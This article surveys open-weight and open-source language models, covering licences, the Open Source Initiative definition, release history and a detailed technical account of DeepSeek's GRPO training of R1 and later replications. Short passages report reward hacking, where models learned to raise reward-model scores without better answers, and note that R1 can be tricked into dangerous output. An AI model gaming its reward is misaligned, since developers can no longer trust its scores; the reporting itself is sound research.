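# Open-weight and open-source language models and their effect on AI research

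## What "open" means for a language model

An open-weight language model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they determine how it responds. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic run ChatGPT and Claude on their own computers, and users send text in and get text back. People often call downloadable models "open source", but that term has a stricter definition, borrowed from software, and most downloadable models don't meet that definition. These differences matter for research because some experiments need only a chat window, some need the weights, and others need the text the model was trained on.

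### How developers make a language model

Training starts with a network whose weights are random numbers. The developer feeds it text from websites, books and code, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the network gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. If the text reads "Paris is the capital of France" and the network gave "France" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, and at a probability of 0.9 it would be about 0.1. The program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

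Developers call this stage pretraining and the resulting model a base model. A base model can continue a text, but it has not been trained to follow instructions. If the prompt is a question, the model may continue with more questions, because the web contains many lists of questions.

The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller dataset. Typically, the developer collects requests paired with good answers and trains the model on them, using the same next-token procedure, until it answers in a similar way.

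Reinforcement learning trains a model without anyone writing out good answers. The model generates several attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For a maths problem or a piece of code, a program can check the final answer or run the tests. Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward. When the attempts come from the current version of the model rather than a stored collection, the training is online reinforcement learning, a technique the Chinese company DeepSeek did much to popularize.

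### What a developer can publish

Pretraining uses a collection of text, along with code to filter that text and run the training. It produces the weights of the base model and usually some intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning use further examples, problem sets and scoring programs, and produce the final weights. When people say that a company has "released" a model, most mean that it has released these final weights. The developer can also write a paper about any of this, and has to choose a licence, which sets the legal terms on which others may use the files.

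Developers release different combinations of these items. In *The benefits of open-source AI*, Blankvoort (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which described its reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, well enough for others to adopt it quickly but left its high-quality dataset somewhat obscure. Outsiders could therefore rebuild the algorithm, but they had to run experiments to find out how much of the model's ability came from the algorithm and how much from the data. Blankvoort also argues for releasing checkpoints, which get less attention than they deserve. Researchers can test a series of checkpoints to see when in training an ability first appears.

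The levels below run from least to most open. I̶n practice the boundaries are a little blurry, mostly because of licences.

| Level | What the developer publishes | What an outsider can do | Example, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed model | Access through an app or programming interface | Send prompts and study the answers | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |
| Open-weight model, licence with conditions | Weights, usually with a technical report | Run, inspect and fine-tune the model; some commercial uses need the developer's agreement | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) |
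| Open-weight model, permissive licence | Weights, usually with a technical report | All of that, and sell the model as a service without asking | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek) |
| Fully open model | Weights, training data, training code and documentation | Also search the training data, and retrain the model with one thing changed | Apertus (a Swiss public consortium) |

Researchers can run experiments on an open-weight model that they can't run on a closed one. With the weights on their own machine, they can record the numbers that pass between the network's layers while it works, alter some of them, and see how the answer changes. They can also fine-tune the model in ways its developer would never have agreed to. A downloaded copy also stays the same when the developer changes its service. DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September it would answer every request for its V4-Pro model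 with the newer V4.1-Flash. Researchers in the middle of testing V4-Pro through DeepSeek's interface had to stop or change models, but those with a downloaded copy could continue.

Some questions about a model are still hard to answer with only its weights. A model that does well on a mathematics test may have learned mathematics, or its training data may have contained the test questions, a problem known as contamination. Researchers can search the data for the questions if the model is fully open, but can only look for indirect signs if it is open-weight. They also need the data and the training code to run a clean experiment on whether some batch of text caused a particular behavior, because this means training the model again without that batch. Retraining takes a good deal of computing, so people tend to do it with small models.

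A model that can be downloaded may also be too large for the user to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters (here, the same thing as weights), according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. They take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and still 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. The model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters, here 104 billion, at each step. That saves computation but not much memory, since the next token may need different experts. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the compressed version of Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre chips. A university group may have access to such a machine, but a student with a laptop will have to use a model a hundred times smaller.

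### The Open Source Initiative's definition and the charge of open-washing

The Open Source Initiative is the non-profit that looks after the standard definition of open-source software. In October 2024 it published a separate definition for AI. Under it, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Since a right to modify is worth little without the materials, the Open Source Initiative also lists what the developer has to supply:

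- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system;
- "data information", meaning a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The data information must describe where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list the publicly available and third-party data, with instructions for obtaining each. The definition applies the same requirements to the phrase "open source weights", so weights published alone don't qualify.

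Most of the argument has been about data, particularly the difference between describing a dataset and releasing it. All Things Open published a defence of the compromise. European law has exceptions that let developers train on copyrighted text but not redistribute it, so a rule that every dataset must be public could force developers to break the law. It would also rule out any open-source model trained on medical records. This seems right, but the compromise has a drawback for science, because nobody can search a description for a leaked test question. The Open Source Initiative's own explanation, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, goes a little further than the listing requirement and includes all legally shareable training data among the components.

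Few well-known models meet these requirements. In slides from January 2025, the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European group that promotes open-source practice in organisations, gave Pythia and OLMo as examples of open-source AI. Both come from non-profit laboratories, EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI. The group classed Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite as not open source. The Decoder also reported that Llama falls short, and identified the requirement for detail about training data as the one most developers don't meet.

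Critics call it "open-washing" when a company advertises a model as open source but withholds the data and code. Meta has drawn the most criticism for this, because it called Llama open source while its licence prohibited certain uses and the company did not say where the training data came from. Nearly all large developers do the same, however. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the Initiative asks for. (Mozilla prints the Initiative's ten-point definition of open-source software beside this finding, but the data requirement belongs to the AI definition.) Mozilla's introduction mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together, so full openness is possible at a national scale.

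The open-source label helps a company recruit and attract customers. It can also reduce its legal obligations in Europe, where the AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties, provided they pose no systemic risk, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Developers are understandably reluctant to publish their training data, because doing so gives rivals a valuable asset and shows copyright holders what they could complain about. The charge of open-washing is about the label, so a company can answer it by using a different one, as Mistral did with Large 4, whose licence has "Open-Weight" in its name.

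### From GPT-2 to the Muse models

Arguments over release go back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text, so it published a much smaller version first and then larger ones in stages, ending with the full model that November. It did not publish the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. From 2020 the best language models were closed, so groups such as EleutherAI built smaller open ones they could study.

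Meta released Llama in February 2023, at first giving the weights only to researchers who applied and were approved. About a week later, somebody posted the files online. In July, Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence, and Mistral released its first open-weight models the same year. By 2024, the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, was competitive with closed models.

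DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI already sold such a model but had kept the training method private. DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, together with a paper on how it had trained the model. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. They were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but the company kept their training data private.

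Meta moved in the opposite direction in April 2026, when it followed Llama with Muse Spark, a closed model. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark, with open weights under Apache 2.0. It released a second open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, after launching the more advanced Muse Wonder as a closed product. According to TechCentral.ie, Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. So Meta still publishes weights, but its open models are no longer necessarily its best.

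### Who publishes the strongest open-weight models

In late 2026 most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese: Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Xiaomi. Mistral is the main European one. Their ranking changes often and can depend on what counts as open. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points on its general index and called it the top open-weight model, though Moonshot had promised but not yet released the weights. Among models that people could download, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led with 32. The best closed model scored 58, so it led open-weight models by 12 points if Kimi K3.1 Pro is counted as one and by 26 if it is not.

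TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that Moonshot kept the promise in the first week of November, when it put the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The release was awkward for Mistral, which had published the weights of Large 4 on 29 October. Stanciuc reports that Mistral called Large 4 the strongest open model for agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs code over many steps. Mistral based the claim partly on a score of 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one point above GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on that test in runs by Artificial Analysis.

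Mistral's release also shows why researchers should record which version of a model they used. The company had offered a preview of Large 4 through its interface three weeks earlier, and that preview scored 28% on the same test. Mistral did more reinforcement learning before releasing the weights, so results from the preview don't apply to the downloadable model of the same name.

HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises figures from the engineer Sebastian Raschka in which Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the top open-weight model on 3 December. Most of the open models he tracks came out two to six months after closed models with equal scores. In a ranking from the end of November in HeadTopics' *Classement IA*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is second among open models, followed by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and the older Kimi K3. Alibaba has published weights for models in its Qwen3.8 series.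 Its newer Qwen4 Max does well in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of user votes, but readers can't tell from that ranking whether the model's weights are public.

Open-weight models are released under licences with different terms. DeepSeek lists V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use as long as the copyright notice is kept. Z.ai, Alibaba and Xiaomi have also mostly chosen MIT or Apache 2.0 for their open releases, though terms can change between versions. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Metro Libre, the licence permits use, modification, fine-tuning and redistribution, but a company that sells access to the model and bills more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name.

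Mistral's terms are stricter on this point. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Large 4's modified MIT licence lets companies train the model further and use it commercially, but anyone who wants to offer it to others as a service needs a commercial licence from Mistral, whatever their size. Conditions like these hardly affect a laboratory that wants to fine-tune a model and publish what it finds, but they matter to the hosting companies from which many researchers without their own data-centre chips rent access. They are also incompatible with the Open Source Initiative's first freedom, which is to use a system for any purpose without asking permission.

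## What the DeepSeek papers disclosed about online reinforcement learning

DeepSeek explained its training method in three papers. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the GRPO algorithm and applied it to a small mathematics model. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) came out with the R1 model in January, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Together, the papers give the full algorithm and most of the training recipe, but very little of the data.

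### What outsiders knew about OpenAI's o1

When DeepSeek released R1, researchers outside OpenAI knew that the company's reasoning model, o1, did better when it wrote a longer chain of thought (the working before its answer), but they had little idea how OpenAI had trained it. The next day, Interconnects, a newsletter on training language models, published *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025). The article pointed out that pretraining and instruction-following each had a founding paper that everyone could work from, whereas reasoning had only blog posts, some of them possibly misleading. OpenAI was rumoured to have applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, but nobody outside the company could say how that worked.

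Some researchers trained a second model to grade each step of a solution. Others used search, in which a program explores many partial solutions and continues the promising ones, as chess programs do. *DeepSeek-R1* lists these approaches, along with earlier reinforcement learning, and says that none had matched o1's general reasoning. A group with a limited budget had to guess which approach to pursue.

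### Online and offline training

A developer who has a set of maths problems with known answers can have a model attempt each problem several times, then fine-tune it on the correct attempts. This is offline training, because all the attempts come from the model as it was at the start. In online training, the model keeps generating new attempts as its weights change.

Shao and colleagues compared online training with training on stored answers, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned to solve maths problems. In both cases they trained the model only on its own correct answers. The scores were similar at first, but the online version later moved clearly ahead on both tests. They explain that the model has hardly changed early in training, so its new answers resemble the stored ones. Later the answers differ a lot, and fresh ones help more. The comparison is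 fairly clean because only the source of the answers differs. However, they report it as curves without exact figures, and for one small model, so it is better evidence that online training helps than of how much it helps.

GRPO did better still in the same experiment. It also trains online, but it makes wrong answers less likely as well as making correct ones more likely, and it adjusts the size of each change to the score. With GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Shao and colleagues found an improvement when they took a majority vote over several answers, but not when they counted a problem as solved if any of the answers was correct. This raised a doubt about what the training adds, which later researchers investigated.

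### PPO and its value model

A reward of 1 for a correct answer is much more informative when the model nearly always fails the problem than when it nearly always solves it. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore compare each reward with the expected reward, called the baseline. The difference is called the advantage.

Before GRPO, developers mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value model. While the model in training, called the policy, writes an answer, the value model predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO then makes tokens more likely if the outcome was better than predicted and less likely if it was worse.

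The value model is usually about as large as the main one, so it takes up a lot of memory and computation. It must also predict the final score from a partial answer, which is hard when the answer involves long reasoning. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek explains that the only reward often arrives at the end of the answer, and that a reasoning model may write a good deal and then correct it.

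### How GRPO works

GRPO needs no value model. The main model writes several answers to the same question, and the group's average score is the baseline. In the form that Guo and colleagues give, training looks for the weights that maximize

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big)\right]$$

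where

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

$$D_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-1.$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\mathcal{J}(\theta)$ is the quantity to maximize.
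- $q$ is a question, $G$ is the number of answers the model writes to it, and $o_i$ is the $i$-th answer.
- $\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$ is the probability that the current model gives answer $o_i$ to question $q$.
- $\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)$ is the same probability for the copy of the model that wrote the answers.
- $\rho_i$ is the ratio of those two probabilities. It is above 1 if training has made the answer more likely since the model wrote it.
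- $r_i$ is the answer's score, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which is the distance from the group's mean in standard deviations.
- $\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)$ is $\rho_i$, or the nearer limit if $\rho_i$ is outside the range. The developer chooses $\varepsilon$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i\mid q)$ is the probability under a reference copy of the model, $D_i$ estimates how far the current model has moved from that copy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily to penalize the movement.
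- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over questions and over groups of answers from the old copy.

The term $\rho_i A_i$ increases when an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely or one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. Clipping stops the objective from rising further once a good answer's ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$ or a bad answer's ratio drops below $1-\varepsilon$. For the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, Guo and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which is very loose. The lower limit is then −9, and a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so clipping affects only good answers that have become more than eleven times as likely. They say that a lower value cuts off learning from many tokens and a higher one can make training unstable.

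Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training therefore pushes the probability of each correct answer up strongly and that of each wrong answer down weakly. If seven of the eight had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65.

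If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so in practice programs add a tiny number to the divisor, which makes every advantage zero. The model learns nothing about the question from such a group, because the only part of the objective that still has an effect is the penalty for moving away from the reference copy.

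The model must therefore already solve a problem some of the time. If it has a 1% chance on each attempt, a group of 16 answers has about a 15% chance of including at least one success, and a group of 64 has about a 47% chance. Shao and colleagues used groups of 64, and DeepSeek used groups of 16 for R1. The need for some initial success is one reason Interconnects advised anyone who wanted to repeat the work to start from a very strong base model.

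Shao and colleagues wrote the objective slightly differently, computing the ratio for each token and dividing each answer's total by its length. Later researchers proposed changing both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation.

DeepSeek also compared GRPO with PPO on the MATH problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. According to the supplement, PPO did considerably worse with the default value of the setting that controls how it spreads credit over the tokens, but came close to GRPO after DeepSeek tuned that setting. GRPO's main advantage seems to be that it is cheaper and easier to run, so a laboratory that already had a well-tuned PPO system would have had less reason to switch. GRPO also doesn't need to keep a second large model in memory, which matters a lot for a university group with a few chips.

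### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model, without fine-tuning it on worked solutions beforehand, and called the result R1-Zero. In a short prompt, DeepSeek told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but deliberately gave no advice on how to reason.

Guo and colleagues used two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward was a verifiable reward for correct answers and working code, and the format reward was for using the markers. They avoided neural reward models, which are networks trained to score answers, because they had found that a model can learn to get high scores without giving better answers, a problem called reward hacking. This choice restricted the training to problems with checkable answers, so DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs.

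Each training step used sixteen answers to each of 32 questions, and DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps. The model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, enough for sixteen steps, so the answers used in the last of those steps came from a copy of the model that was fifteen updates old. Online training allows a short delay like this. Interconnects compared the number of steps with that of the Allen Institute's open Tülu 3 project, which normally ran for hundreds of steps, and for only about 50 on its largest models.

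On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. The *DeepSeek-R1* preprint gives 71.0% instead of 77.9%, so figures from the two versions aren't directly comparable. The 15.6% baseline makes the method look a little better than it is, because it comes from a base model that had no training in answering questions. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2%.

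The answers also became much longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. In the preprint, DeepSeek called one such passage an "aha moment". In the supplement, it counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and became common only after about step 8,000. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which produced a jump in both accuracy and length, so it is hard to tell how much of the late change in style came from the higher limit.

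Although the reinforcement learning used no worked examples, DeepSeek says in the supplement that the base model's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions. It says this let the model produce plausible attempts for the reinforcement learning to select from.

### How DeepSeek turned R1-Zero into R1

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model from the same base in four stages:

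1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Many began as R1-Zero's correct answers, which people and DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote in a more conversational style. The result was the intermediate model Dev1.
2. It applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. This gave Dev2.
3. It had the model from stage 2 answer many questions and kept the correct answers, which made about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 others on subjects such as writing, translation and factual questions, then fine-tuned the base model again on the whole set to get Dev3.
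4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, using checkable problems together with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. This gave R1.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (maths, %) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese maths olympiad, %) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
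| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing, %) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions, %) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers, %) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

After training on the readable examples, Dev1 scored nearly 19 points lower on AIME than R1-Zero, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of that loss. R1 finished less than two points above R1-Zero on AIME and did worse on CNMO and GPQA. The later stages mainly improved programming, instruction following, and how much people liked the answers. R1-Zero was therefore the more useful release for studying where the mathematical ability came from, even though far fewer people would want to chat with it.

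The final stage also shows why DeepSeek had avoided neural reward models earlier. When DeepSeek trained against the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

DeepSeek found that users preferred reasoning in the first person, so it rewrote the first-stage examples for R1 that way. It warns in the supplement that the vivid style mostly reflects DeepSeek's design choices and may lead people to trust the model too much. Researchers therefore can't assume that wording such as "I" and "let me check" in R1's reasoning emerged on its own.

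R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on AIME (79.8% against 79.2%) and Codeforces (a rating of 2,029 against 2,061), but trailed it on GPQA (71.5% against 75.7%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports instead of running the tests itself, because it had trouble accessing o1's API from mainland China.

### The small models and the failed experiments

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from the third stage to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. This is distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 55.5% on AIME and the 32-billion-parameter version 72.6%, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. The smallest scored 28.9%, more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 16.0%, though it was far behind Claude on science questions and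 on one of the two programming tests. People who could not have run R1 itself could now use models that produced long chains of thought.

*DeepSeek-R1* also tests whether a small model could learn as much from reinforcement learning alone as from distillation. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled version. DeepSeek concluded that distillation takes less compute and works better for small models, but that going beyond the best existing models may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning. The comparison involves one base model and one recipe, so it doesn't establish how far a small model could get with better training. The distilled version also depended on the reinforcement learning DeepSeek had already done to train R1. DeepSeek found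 that reinforcement learning improved the distilled models further, but left that work to others.

The preprint briefly describes two approaches that failed. One was the process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step, to judge whether a step was correct, and to stop the main model from exploiting the scores. However, Shao and colleagues had found that scoring each step worked better than scoring only the whole answer. Their model was much smaller and their training was shorter, which may be why these problems didn't appear.

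The other failed approach was Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind DeepMind's Go programs. A text can continue in vastly more ways at each point than a game of Go, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, but it then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also had trouble training a value model good enough to guide the search. It cautions that its failures don't prove that either approach is hopeless. Publishing them was still useful because both approaches were among the main guesses about how o1 worked, and laboratories rarely report failed attempts.

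### What peer review added

*Nature* published the revised paper on 17 September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, it was apparently the first peer-reviewed paper on a major language model. In response to the referees, DeepSeek described the model in less human terms and added technical detail, including more on the training data and safety.

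The new figure that got the most attention was the cost of $294,000. In the supplement, DeepSeek breaks it down into 101,000 hours of chip time for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1, all on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The base model had already cost about $6 million, so the total computing cost was nearer $6.3 million. The breakdown also omits salaries and the trial experiments that DeepSeek ran on a 30-billion-parameter model. The figure does show that once a strong base model exists, this stage of training, which teaches it to reason, can cost about a twentieth as much as the base model did. DeepSeek had published the base model's weights, so other groups could start from the same model.

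DeepSeek also reported that it tried to keep test questions out of the training data by removing any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution. This eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. The filter can't catch reworded questions, and DeepSeek accepts that tests from before 2024 may be contaminated.

Guo and colleagues rate R1's safety as moderate, about level with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when the model is used with DeepSeek's own filtering system. They acknowledge that users can trick the model into giving dangerous instructions and that further fine-tuning can weaken the protections in a public model.

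### The charge that R1 copied OpenAI's models

In January 2025, news outlets reported that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. If so, R1 would be partly distilled from those models, and the papers would be weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning can do. The *Nature* referees raised the question, and DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American.

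DeepSeek conceded a weaker version of the charge. In the supplement, it says that it trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose in the final phase of pretraining. Any developer that collected text from the web after ChatGPT's release would have the same problem to some degree.

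Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure R1 wasn't trained on OpenAI examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough not to need them. This argument is reasonable, but it shows only that DeepSeek could have done without the examples, not that it did. Settling the matter would require searching the training data, which DeepSeek has not published.

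### What DeepSeek did not publish

Interconnects criticized the January preprint at the time for omitting the data, the reward values, and any description of the software. DeepSeek added some of this information to the *Nature* version during peer review.

| Item | January 2025 preprint | *Nature* version and supplement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm | Full GRPO objective | The same, with a comparison to PPO |
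| Rewards | Types of reward, but not their sizes | 1 or 0 for maths answers; accuracy and format weighted equally |
| Training settings | Almost none | Learning rate, answers per question, length limits, number of steps |
| Reinforcement learning questions | General subjects | Number of each type, and samples |
| Fine-tuning examples | About 800,000, in two broad groups | Number and average length by subject, and samples |
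| Training software | No description | Description of the main parts |
| Computing cost | None | 147,000 chip-hours |

DeepSeek kept private the pretraining text, most of the reinforcement learning questions and most of the 800,000 fine-tuning examples. Guo and colleagues list R1-Zero, R1, the distilled models and data samples as released, but not the full training code, the reward models or Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. Outsiders could therefore check R1's scores by running it, but to check how DeepSeek had produced it, they had to write the training software and collect the questions themselves.

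DeepSeek's published figures for the number of training questions don't appear to match. Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and went through the training set 1.6 times, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions. The supplement's table of reasoning questions adds up to about 80,000, or 88,000 if that total doesn't already include a separate set of bug-fixing problems. One possible explanation is that R1-Zero was trained on a larger set of questions than R1, but nobody outside DeepSeek can check this because only samples of the data are available.

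## Replication studies after DeepSeek-R1

Other groups began trying to fill the gaps in DeepSeek's account within days of R1's release. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) surveys more than twenty such projects. Some fine-tuned a smaller model on R1's answers, as DeepSeek had done to make its distilled models. Others ran the reinforcement learning themselves, usually on a base model, as DeepSeek had done for R1-Zero.

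### Training on R1's answers

Hugging Face started Open-R1 to rebuild the whole R1 pipeline in public, beginning with distillation. It took about 220,000 maths problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, and had R1 write two to four solutions to each. It checked most of the solutions with Math-Verify, a program that compares a final answer with the correct one, and used a Llama model to judge 12% of them. Training on the best 94,000 problems worked better than training on all of them, possibly because the rest were easier.

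The Chinese company Qihoo 360 was more selective about the training problems for Light-R1. Its team had a small model attempt a million problems, then collected R1's solutions to about 76,000 that the small model rarely solved. A second round of fine-tuning used some 3,600 problems that were also difficult for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter (32B) distilled model.

Zhang and colleagues collected these AIME 2024 scores from the projects' own papers. "Instruct" marks a model that Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

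| Project | Worked examples | Starting model | AIME 2024 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | 800,000 | Qwen2.5-32B base | 72.6 |
| AM | 1.4 million | Qwen2.5-32B base | 72.7 |
| Light-R1 | 76,000, then 3,600 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 73.0 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 68.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 57.1 |
| s1 (version 1.1) | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 56.7 |
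| DeepSeek's distilled 7B model | 800,000 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 |
| Open-R1 | Solutions to 94,000 problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 36.7 |

At 32 billion parameters, models trained on open datasets matched DeepSeek's model, which was trained on private data. Light-R1 did so with a tenth as many examples as DeepSeek used, all of them in maths. At 7 billion parameters, none of the distillation projects in the survey came close to DeepSeek's 55.5%. A shortage of examples doesn't seem to be the reason, since Synthetic-1 had 894,000 and its 7B model scored 30.0%.

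The scores are only roughly comparable. DeepSeek and AM fine-tuned base models, while most of the others started from Instruct models, which seem to learn more efficiently from such examples. Only the Light-R1 and LIMO reports mention removing test questions from the training data. Light-R1's team found that several other datasets, including Open-R1's and OpenThoughts', contained part of MATH500, a standard set of 500 maths problems. Published accounts also disagree about which models did better. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) says that the OpenThoughts model beat DeepSeek's distilled model on MATH500, but in the survey it scored lower, at 90.6% against 94.3%.

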